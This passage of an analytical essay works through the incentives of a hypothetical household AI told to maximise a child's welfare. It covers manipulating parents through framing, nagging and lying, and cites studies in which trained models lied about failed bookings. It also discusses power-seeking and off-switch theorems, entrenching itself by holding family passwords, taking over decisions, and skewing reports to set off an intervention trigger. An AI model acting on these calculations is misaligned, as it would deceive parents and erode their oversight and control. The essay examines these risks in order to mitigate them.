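Suppose that wearing down the father's objection takes some weeks of reminders and a few tense dinners, and that this friction costs the girl 2 points. The new school then gains her 0.5 points a month. (These numbers are invented too, and the monthly points are on a separate scale from the 8 points above.) After m months:

Net gain = 0.5 × m − 2

The campaign breaks even at four months. An assistant that looks ahead only three months would leave the father alone, because over that period the campaign would be a net loss of 0.5 points. Over ten years, the school yields 60 points against 2 points of friction, so the campaign would still be worthwhile if the dinners were twenty times as bad.

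A designer could shorten the assistant's time horizon, but few parents would want an assistant that ignores everything more than three months away, including the future health of the girl's teeth.

The calculation also assumes that the benefit lasts. It probably does for the school, since the parents only have to agree for long enough to sign a form. An earlier bedtime needs their agreement every night. If it also gained her 0.5 points a month, but each campaign wore off after three months, a campaign would subtract 2 points and add only 1.5, so it would not be worthwhile over any horizon. An assistant with a long horizon should therefore have the strongest incentive to influence decisions that are hard to reverse, which are also the ones parents most need to make for themselves.

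An assistant that looks further ahead also has to count some later losses. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the father notices the campaign and disconnects the assistant, and that the girl would lose 30 points over the years as a result. The expected loss rises from 2 points to 5. Over ten years the campaign's expected gain is still much larger than that, and the assistant now has a reason to make the campaign harder to notice.

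If a designer tries to avoid this by scoring the assistant on what the parents want, someone has to decide whether that means what they want before or after the assistant has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment that answer this differently, and all of them have serious flaws.

Six ways of setting the AI's objective can reward unwanted influence. Counting people's ratings at the time gives the AI a reason to convert Bob, and counting only their final ratings lets it ignore every earlier objection. Counting only their initial ratings can lock them into views they would have outgrown, or push them into a life they will hate, as when a man longs to be a poet but is miserable once he becomes one. The AI could also use the ratings people would have had without it, use one set of ratings that the designer considers correct, or look only one step ahead,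 but none of these reliably removes the problem.

The remaining two definitions are too cautious. One forbids the AI from changing how a person's preferences would otherwise have developed. The other allows only behavior that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, so in Bob's case the AI can do nothing. The AI probably couldn't help with the school either, since a father who opposes the move and a father who has come to support it would disagree about almost any help. These are toy examples, so they show how each definition can fail but not how often it would.

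### Informing, nagging, framing and lying

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine for themselves, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Nagging doesn't fit neatly into either category, since every reminder may contain a good reason.

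The table shows four methods applied to the school decision, where moving is again worth 8 points more than staying. The probabilities for the two summaries are the same as before, and the other figures are new and made up.

| Method | Chance that the parents choose the move | Expected gain | Cost to the girl | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing: an even-handed summary | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
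| Nagging: a reminder every evening | 0.7 | 5.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Selective framing: the bus ride in the last line | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Deception: a false claim that places run out on Friday | 0.95 | 7.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

Lying has an expected loss of 2 points, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the parents find out and a loss of 20 points if they do. The welfare score distinguishes the methods only by how well they work and how much they reduce the girl's welfare. Honest information ranks last here, and lying ranks below framing only because the assistant might get caught. If the chance of discovery fell to one in a hundred, lying would score 7.4 points and rank first. If the parents were perceptive enough to spot any slant and stop trusting the assistant, honesty could rank first.

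### Do language models manipulate people?

Penalizing lying may not be enough to stop an assistant from manipulating parents. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one of four settings, users asked it to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

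In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users and gave the others appropriate advice. In its written reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. These are old results from a small model and involved no real people. They show that training on a flawed score can teach a model to manipulate, and that blocking the crudest manipulation can make it subtler.

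Akbulut and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, they gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When it was explicitly told to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained one, but this didn't make it significantly more persuasive on policy. This is some evidence against the table's large gap between honest and slanted advice, but it is limited because the model argued for one side in both conditions.

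Parents may also ask to be influenced. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were at least moderate cases. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them, and Claude sometimes called people it had never heard from "toxic" or "narcissistic". In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to at least moderate cases more often than to the average conversation. If the mother asked whether her husband was being unreasonable about the bus, she might well welcome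 a clear verdict.

### Does persuasion work, and does it last?

AI models can change people's actions as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults chatted for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the wavering mother would be easier to influence than the father. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to take part.

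AI's effects on people's opinions often fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted at least two weeks and grew. If most changes in opinion fade, the assistant has less to gain from persuading parents about bedtimes, which they decide repeatedly, but may still have plenty to gain from persuading them about schools, which they choose rarely.

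Two trials studied parents, so they are closer to the family setting. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which encouraged them to have their child vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The chat raised their stated intention to vaccinate, but no more than official health leaflets did. The effect was gone by day 45, and the parents who had used the chatbot reported no more vaccinations than the control group.

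Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, got a different result with 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China. Parents in half of the school classes had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. Of these parents, 7.1% booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the others. But the chatbot made no significant difference to how many parents said they were willing to have their daughters vaccinated. Perhaps it mainly helped already willing parents follow through. Either way, an assistant might change what parents do for their child without much changing what they think.

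How much a household assistant could change parents' minds is still unknown, because none of these studies tests an assistant that a family uses for years, that reads the family's messages, and that tries to influence one person for the sake of another. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) comes close in one respect. Its 1,035 American participants discussed everyday matters with an assistant that had a hidden goal, which for some of them was to support their own well-being rather than their children's. The vaccine trials covered one medical decision with a widely accepted right answer, which the school decision lacks.

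### Giving no credit for changed minds

One remedy is to score the assistant on how the girl would do if the assistant had not influenced her parents' choice. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what that part should be like and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective counts all of an action's effects on the score except those that pass through the delicate part.

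For the school decision, it would work like this:

1. The designer marks the parents' choice as delicate and picks a default action, say the even-handed summary.
2. The designer estimates what the parents would choose after the default action. Here, they choose the move with probability 0.4.
3. The assistant scores every action as if the parents would still choose the move with probability 0.4, whatever it actually tells them. All other effects on the girl count as usual.

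Let a be the assistant's action, ā the default action, Z the parents' choice and U the girl's welfare. An ordinary maximizer scores an action by E[U(a, Z under a)], while the path-specific objective uses E[U(a, Z under ā)]. Under the path-specific objective, the slanted summary loses its 4-point advantage and scores 63.2, the same as the even-handed one. Help with homework still counts in full, because it affects the girl's welfare without going through her parents' choice.

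Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent also takes the short route. Likewise, the family's assistant would help with the enrollment form if the parents changed their minds on their own.

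The assistant also loses credit for useful advice, as it did with the faster bus that the parents had overlooked. Suppose an email mentions that the girl's present school is about to drop its advanced math group, and the parents miss it. Telling them would raise the chance of the move from 0.4 to 0.7, which is worth 2.4 points to her. But the assistant gets no credit for this gain, so it will keep quiet if writing the message takes any effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of a similar trade-off, in which efforts to reduce manipulation could make AI systems less useful, for example in education.

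Giving the assistant credit for correcting the parents' factual beliefs, but not for changing their values, could still reward the slanted summary, because everything in it is true. A separate rule requiring the assistant to tell the parents anything important about a decision they are weighing seems more promising. A welfare maximizer would have an incentive to depart from this rule whenever the facts might lead the parents to choose the school it judged worse for the child. With the path-specific objective, the assistant gains nothing from how the parents react, so it has much less reason to depart from the rule.

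The method also depends on what the designer marks as delicate. If the designer marks only the parents' opinions, an assistant could still gain by getting them to act without changing what they think, as may have happened in the Chinese trial. Someone also has to estimate what the parents would have chosen after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't establish such effects beyond a single step, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulation of the family.

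An assistant may influence people even without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, and parents' opinions may not be stable in this sense. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism, and opinions moved in favor of feminism even when the AI had no instructions to take a side.

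The assistant could also bypass the parents by sending in the enrollment form itself. The girl would then change schools whatever her parents had chosen, and the assistant would score 68 instead of 63.2. The objective holds the parents' choice fixed at a 0.4 chance of moving, but it doesn't rule this out.

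## The incentive to take over family decisions

If the assistant submits the enrollment form itself, the father can still object to the bus ride, but his objection no longer affects where his daughter goes to school. He loses his say in the decision even if the new school suits her and he would have given in by the summer. An assistant told to maximize the girl's welfare counts that loss only if it affects her.

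### How much the parents' choices still matter

Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. More exactly, it is the mutual information between the person's actions and the state of the world some steps later, or how much you learn about the outcome by finding out what the person did. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

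Suppose the present school sends the parents a form with two boxes, "returning" and "leaving", and they are equally likely to tick either. If the assistant mails the form as they filled it in, their choice determines the outcome, and their empowerment over the choice of school is 1 bit. If the assistant always sends "leaving", their empowerment is 0. If it changes half of the "returning" forms to "leaving", their empowerment is about 0.31 bits. (The girl then leaves three times in four, so the outcome has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.5 bits remain on average once we know which box the parents ticked.) Tampering with one form in four therefore removes more than two-thirds of their empowerment.

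*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to people who share a space with somebody else's AI assistant. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't plan their own work. In the paper's terms, the assistant serves a user, and anyone else present is a bystander. Under the welfare mandate, the girl is the user and her parents are bystanders, even though they pay for the assistant.

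Bystander disempowerment is the amount by which a bystander's total empowerment over the whole period is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant in the same setting. This measure can detect a loss that a check on outcomes would miss. For example, both schools may still be open to the girl after the assistant takes over the forms, but her parents' choice no longer determines which one she attends. Yang and colleagues argue that attainable utility preservation, an impact measure based on the agent's own ability to pursue other goals, could also miss such a loss.

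They also prove a condition under which the loss occurs. Call an act a trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it gives the user more influence over the future and the bystander less. The bystander loses influence overall if η × δ > ε, where η is the number of extra trade-offs the trained assistant makes (later ones count for less), δ is the least influence the bystander loses from each one, and ε is the most the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. For example, twenty extra trade-offs at 0.3 bits each would take 6 bits of influence from the parents, so they would lose overall if the assistant's other help gave them at most 4.

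The theorem is little more than accounting, and it doesn't show how common such acts are. It does seem to carry over to the welfare mandate, because the proof uses only the bystander's losses and so would work just as well for acts that improve the girl's diet as for acts that widen her options. Parents who no longer do the shopping may well gain a lot elsewhere, as a defender of the assistant could argue, because they have free evenings and can do more with them. But adding everything up in bits hides what the parents lost, since a few free evenings could offset the loss of the school decision.

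### Experiments in a small grid world

Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated worlds. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each head for their own goal, which reappears somewhere else when they reach it. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four capability levels and trained assistants, each with one of two objectives. Under goal inference, the assistant works out where the user wants to go and helps the user get there. Under empowerment maximization, it ignores the user's goal and tries to give the user's moves as much effect as possible. Neither objective accounts for the bystander. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

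| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results while the assistant was weak, but very different ones once it could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's route, and freezing removes that noise. The empowerment calculation already models the bystander as moving at random, so freezing adds little. If they are right, the welfare mandate is probably closer to goal inference, because it gives the assistant a target and the parents' actions can push the result away from it.

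A more capable assistant sometimes disempowered the bystander less. Under empowerment maximization, the disempowerment rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had a body and could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. Under goal inference, the drop from 61% to 58% was not statistically significant. This suggests that a more capable assistant would not always take more control from the parents. It might get the girl to bed on time by finding a story she likes, when a less capable one could do so only by locking her tablet against her parents' wishes.

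The researchers also examined the assistant's behavior in the layouts with the most disempowerment. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. The assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

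In another layout, the assistant did harm by omission. A box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Something similar could happen with the school. Suppose the girl's present school needs a reply by Friday to hold her place, and the parents have stopped reading its emails because the assistant deals with them. The assistant prepares the forms for the new school but doesn't reply to the present one. It hasn't acted against any decision the parents made, so a rule about overriding them may not apply, but after Friday they can no longer count on keeping her place at the present school.

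Whether an omission counts as a loss depends on what the assistant is compared with. The reference assistant in these experiments moves at random and sometimes frees the trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves the bystander trapped appears to cause a loss. Compared with having no assistant, it took nothing away. The parents are worse off even compared with having no assistant, because they would have read the email themselves. For a household, the natural comparison is with the family as it was before the assistant arrived, or with an assistant that only does what the family asks.

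The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The test weighted the two people equally, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no correct weighting. A designer who did this for the family would accept a worse result for the girl to leave more decisions to her parents. I think most parents would want that, but the mandate to maximize her welfare forbids it.

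These percentages are not estimates for real homes. The program that generated the layouts deliberately put boxes around the user, so the assistant always had something to fix. The simulated people also never learned, whereas real parents might complain after the second missed deadline, or might get used to it and stop trying. The experiments can't show which. The empowerment estimate covers only the next three steps and assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random during them. It could therefore miss an assistant that waits for the parents to decide and then undoes their decision.

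### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the grid worlds, the assistant's powers were fixed. A family assistant could try to gain more, for example by getting a password or the right to sign forms. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies whether agents with many different goals would do better by gaining and keeping power.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the current one and on what the agent does. Each state carries a reward. The agent sees everything and acts optimally. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

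POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from there. The discount rate γ sets how much the next step counts compared with this one, and E averages over the reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose among three permanent states has a power of 3/4. Unlike empowerment, which measures only how much the agent's actions affect what happens, power averages how well the agent could do at various goals.

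The main results come from counting how many goals favor each choice. Suppose the assistant can end up in one of three lasting situations: switched off, running with the school password, or running without it. A goal assigns them the rewards 3, 1 and 0 in one of six possible orders. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of those orders, so staying on is best in the other four. With ten lasting situations and ten different rewards, being switched off would be best in only a tenth of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. When one choice leads to all the options that another does (after relabeling) and perhaps more, at least as many reshuffled goals favor the first choice as the second. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward therefore tends to avoid shutdown, as long as shutdown is a single state with no way out and there are several other lasting situations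 it can end up in.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals, so the result is not true by definition. They also say that their theorems don't prove that advanced AI will seek power. The theorems cover agents that see all of their surroundings and act optimally, whereas real agents see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop both requirements in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They show that similar tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-maker, provided that changing a setting such as the goal can redirect what the system does. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents, under assumptions that include the agent learning a goal during training.

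### Whether the theorems matter in practice

Turner has since criticized the original result. In a May 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post explaining the theorems, Turner calls it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of taking power from humanity. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If states are counted as the theorems count them, the agent would now prefer Dreamland under most goals. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much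 like being switched off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behavior.

Thorstad's last objection seems to me the strongest. The fact that most reshuffled versions of a goal favor some act is weak evidence about an agent with the original goal. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling the values the person gives these four outcomes would favor a crime, but it doesn't follow that the person came close to being a criminal.

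The household assistant's goal is known, though, so we can ask whether that goal gives it a use for more power, without counting reshuffled goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats an agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other, and more. A maximizer can't expect to do worse in the more powerful situation, because it can always leave the extra options unused. If having a password has no drawbacks of its own, an assistant with any goal would do at least as well with the password as without it.

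Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most of them open some options and close others. Which kind of power an agent prefers depends on its goal. An agent that is satisfied with most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to satisfy wants the power to bring about the few excellent ones. If parents offered the assistant either the right to call an ambulance or the right to choose the child's school, the first kind of agent might choose the ambulance and the second the school.

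### Passwords, signatures and being hard to remove

Suppose ten small school matters will come up over the next year, and each is worth 0.5 points to the girl if it is decided as the assistant recommends. If the assistant has to ask each time, the parents agree to six, which is worth 3 points. If it has standing authority to sign for them, it decides all ten, which is worth 5. The authority therefore adds 2 points, so the assistant has a reason to seek it in January, before it can predict what will come up in May. Its uncertainty about what the girl will need has much the same effect as the unknown goals in the theorems.

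A lasting permission is also useful only if the family keeps the assistant. Suppose the assistant expects to add 12 points to the girl's welfare next year, but there is a 10% chance that her parents remove it on January 1. The expected loss is 1.2 points. If the family kept all its passwords only with the assistant, removing it would be a nuisance, and the chance might fall to 4%. That gains the assistant 0.72 points, more than it stood to gain from deciding which friends come over. It could simply offer to remember the passwords, without resisting anybody, and the parents would probably be grateful.

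The assistant can gain influence without taking any from the parents, at least at first. The mother can still log in after the assistant gets the school password. Tarsney points out that power in this sense isn't always a contest, giving the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. People, or an assistant and a family, compete for power when they want different things and neither side gives way. Shared access to the school account is therefore harmless while everyone agrees about the school. Once they disagree, it matters who sends the form first, and the assistant can send it at any hour.

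### Why the off switch is only a partial answer

A good objection to the household argument is that the parents own the assistant and can turn it off if it goes too far. For a new assistant, that may be all the protection they need. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replies that an AI smarter than any human would expect people to try to turn it off and would prepare for it. The household argument doesn't depend on superhuman planning, because the off switch can also become less effective in more ordinary ways.

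There is even a reason for some assistants to welcome the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that wants what its owner wants, but is unsure what that is, can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. Suppose an act has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10, and the owner knows which. Then:

Expected value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

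Expected value of waiting for the owner = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Switching itself off is worth 0 and acting at once is worth 2, while waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 if the owner always chooses correctly, so the robot should wait for such an owner. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by acting at once when e is above 0.4.

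In the game, the robot serves the person who holds the switch, but under the welfare mandate the parents hold the switch and the assistant serves the girl. If they stop it from sending the form because the bus would ruin their mornings, the assistant counts that as a mistake about her welfare, even though they are right about what they themselves want. The more often they weigh their own interests against hers, the higher e gets and the less reason the assistant has to wait for their decision.

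The assistant also knows things the parents don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human who has less information than the AI, and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate a little can make the AI defer less. An assistant is in a similar position if it has read every email from the school and the parents have read only a few.

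Even if the assistant never interferes with the off switch, the parents may not use it. They first have to notice that something is wrong, and a missed deadline at the old school looks like an ordinary oversight. They may also disagree. If the father wants the assistant gone but the mother relies on it, and switching it off requires both of them, the assistant can stay on by remaining useful to only one parent.

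Parents will tolerate an assistant's interference as long as it bothers them less than losing the assistant would. In the first month, losing it means going back to a paper calendar. After three years, the assistant may hold the passwords, the vaccination records and the only up-to-date list of who picks their daughter up on which day, and the school may write only to the assistant. The parents could still switch it off, but they would tolerate far more interference before they did.

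Parents can keep the off switch useful by making it easy to use. They could write the passwords down, let permissions expire every few months, and make sure that either parent can turn the assistant off without the other. It would also help if they could withdraw one permission at a time. If a father has to give up dentist reminders to stop the assistant from signing forms, he will probably let it keep signing them.

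## A serious-harm trigger as a permission and as a goal

An off switch works only if the parents notice a problem and act on it. A serious-harm trigger would limit the assistant in advance, by letting it override the parents only when the girl faces serious harm. How well this works depends on whether the trigger is a permission or a goal. A permission sets when the assistant may override the parents, without giving it a goal. If the trigger is a goal, the assistant has to make serious harm as unlikely as possible. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a household, so it is an inference from the theorems on incentives. English child-protection law offers a partial check, because some of the same problems have arisen there.

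### Minimizing harm leaves the path in place

The goal version changes only the last node of the causal diagram:

assistant's action → parents' decision → serious harm to the girl

Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to any path from the agent's decision to its score, whether the score measures welfare or harm. The assistant can therefore still have a reason to change the parents' minds, though perhaps in the opposite direction. Suppose the forty-minute bus ride raises the girl's yearly chance of a serious injury from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. An assistant that favored the move because of the harder math would now favor staying, and its slanted summary would list the bus ride first.

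This incentive might be very weak. If a serious injury counts as a loss of 1,000 points, the extra risk amounts to an expected loss of 0.01 points a year, and an assistant that loses 0.1 points for each attempt at influence would leave the school decision alone. But an instruction to make harm "as unlikely as possible" includes no such penalty. The risk never reaches zero, so there is always some left to reduce, and the score doesn't include what the girl gives up. A welfare maximizer could decide that climbing trees is worth the risk of a fall, but a harm minimizer would count only the risk, as it would for sleepovers and bicycles. An assistant that took this goal literally could interfere with more of her childhood than one told to maximize her welfare. A designer could instead ask only that the risk stay below some level, which is a form of mild optimization.

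### What the permission version takes away

The permission version keeps the score the same but removes some of the assistant's actions. The assistant had two ways to get the girl into the new school: send the enrollment form itself, or get the parents to send it. While the trigger is off, the rule forbids it to send the form. The rule also cuts the path through the parents' decision, and so removes the control incentive, only if the parents are equally likely to choose the move whichever of the remaining actions the assistant takes.

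That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the assistant still has the welfare mandate. Sending the form would give the girl an expected welfare of 68. If the rule forbids that, the best remaining action is the slanted summary, which gives 67.2. The rule lowers her expected welfare by only 0.8 points, and she still changes schools nine times out of ten. Her parents keep the right to sign the form but lose much of their influence over its contents.

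The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues removes the assistant's gain from slanting the summary but doesn't stop it from sending the form itself. The permission rule forbids sending the form but leaves the gain from slanting, so while the trigger is off, using both looks better than using either alone. The designer still needs an estimate of what the parents would have chosen by default, and Farquhar and colleagues require that this estimate not depend on anything the assistant's action affects. If the estimate came from a questionnaire that the parents filled in after reading the summary, the assistant would again gain from slanting it.

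When there is no serious harm, a harm threshold also doesn't determine who decides. Archard and colleagues, who oppose such a threshold for disputes over medical treatment, point out that it favors parents only alongside a presumption that parents choose. If the presumption favored doctors, the doctors would choose between two harmless treatments. In a household, the presumption can shift without anybody rewriting the rule. Once the parents have handed over the grocery shopping, the assistant's choice of dinner is the default and overrides nobody. A rule that limits when the assistant may override the parents therefore protects fewer decisions as the family delegates more.

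Sometimes there is no parental decision to protect. *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making* (Wilkinson, 2019) lists situations in which a harm threshold can't settle a medical dispute, including when the parents disagree with each other or are absent. Suppose the mother comes to favor the new school while the father still objects. The rule doesn't specify whether helping her send the form would override anyone.

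### Why the assistant would still watch

A permission protects nobody if the assistant has no reason to use it, so the designer has to make rescuing the girl worth something. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that she faces serious harm. A rescue is worth 1,000 points to her, and a needless intervention, such as a visit from the police over a misheard argument, costs her 50. Then:

Expected value of intervening blind = 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 50 = −39.5

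Expected value of waiting = 0

Expected value with perfect knowledge = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Without more information, the assistant waits. Perfect knowledge of whether the girl is in danger would be worth 10 points to it, compared with 4 for the camera that would have explained why she slept badly. Limiting the assistant to serious harm has therefore not reduced its incentive to watch, because the high stakes outweigh the rarity of the harm. The assistant also has to keep watching, because a girl who was safe yesterday may be in danger today, whereas it can stop looking for the cause of her bad sleep once it knows that the tablet is keeping her awake.

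Watching the family becomes more valuable as the assistant grows more suspicious. With these stakes, intervening without more information makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. Below that level, the value of perfect knowledge in points is 1,000 times the chance of harm, so it is worth 1 point in a family where the chance is 0.1%. If one bad afternoon raises the assistant's estimate from 1% to 3%, the value rises from 10 points to 30, which may be enough to justify a microphone that wasn't justified before.

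The designer should also make the 1,000 points measure how much better off the girl is than if nobody had helped her when she was in danger. If the assistant instead earned 1,000 points per rescue, it could gain by letting a danger develop and then stepping in.

English law sets a lower threshold for investigating a family than for removing a child from it. Under the *Children Act 1989*, a local authority must make enquiries once it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm to a child, whether the harm is already happening or only likely. To remove the child in an emergency, it normally has to persuade a court that there is reasonable cause to believe she is likely to suffer such harm if she is not removed. Suspicion requires less evidence than belief, but the authority still needs a reason to suspect harm to a particular child. The assistant in the calculation has no such reason in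 the girl's case, only a 1% chance that something is wrong, yet that is enough to make a camera worthwhile.

Refusing access to the child can also trigger stronger powers. If parents don't let the authority see her during its enquiries, it must apply for a court order unless it is satisfied that it can safeguard her without one. An unreasonable refusal can justify an emergency order if access is urgent. This makes sense for a social worker who already has a reason to be worried. But if an assistant treated an unplugged kitchen camera as a refusal of access, parents who unplugged it for privacy could end up with less privacy.

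### The incentive to set off the trigger

If the assistant has the welfare mandate in the background, and the trigger gives it wider powers, it may gain from evidence that sets the trigger off. There is a close parallel in research on shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can press its own off button, leave it alone, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Each option changes the probability that the agent shuts down. The agent's preferences depend only on what it expects to follow, not on whether it has tampered with the button. It will reliably press the button if it prefers what follows a press, and reliably prevent a press if it prefers what happens otherwise. The same reasoning seems to apply to a button that gives an agent more power instead of switching it off.

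Whether the assistant wants to set off the trigger depends on how long its new powers last. Suppose the girl is perfectly safe, so setting off the trigger costs her 50 points as before. In return, the assistant gets to settle the five family decisions from the earlier table, and we assume that this is worth their total of 12.5 points every year. Then:

Net gain if the powers last one year = 12.5 − 50 = −37.5

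Net gain if they last until she is 18 = 10 × 12.5 − 50 = 75

With one year of power, the assistant would rather leave the trigger alone unless the danger is real. With four years, it breaks even on a false alarm, and with ten, it gains from one. Suppose it can also raise the chance of the trigger firing from 2% to 10% by choosing what to report. With ten years of power, this is worth 0.08 × 75 = 6 points.

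Without inventing anything, the assistant could pass on its tally of bad days and leave out the good ones, or keep asking the girl whether she is afraid of her father. It could also fail to remind the parents of an asthma checkup and then record that they missed it.

People who must prove harm also have a reason to collect evidence of it. The barristers Gollop and Pope describe an English case in which they both appeared. R, an eleven-year-old girl with profound disabilities, was in the hospital with signs of infection, and her mother felt unable to consent to antibiotics. The local authority started proceedings to take R into care, though it could have advised the hospital to treat this as a single medical question and consult its own lawyers. By their account, the local authority then built its case for significant harm from every occasion on which the mother had not accepted medical advice.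 One allegation, that she had endangered R by giving her a drug she didn't need, failed under cross-examination.

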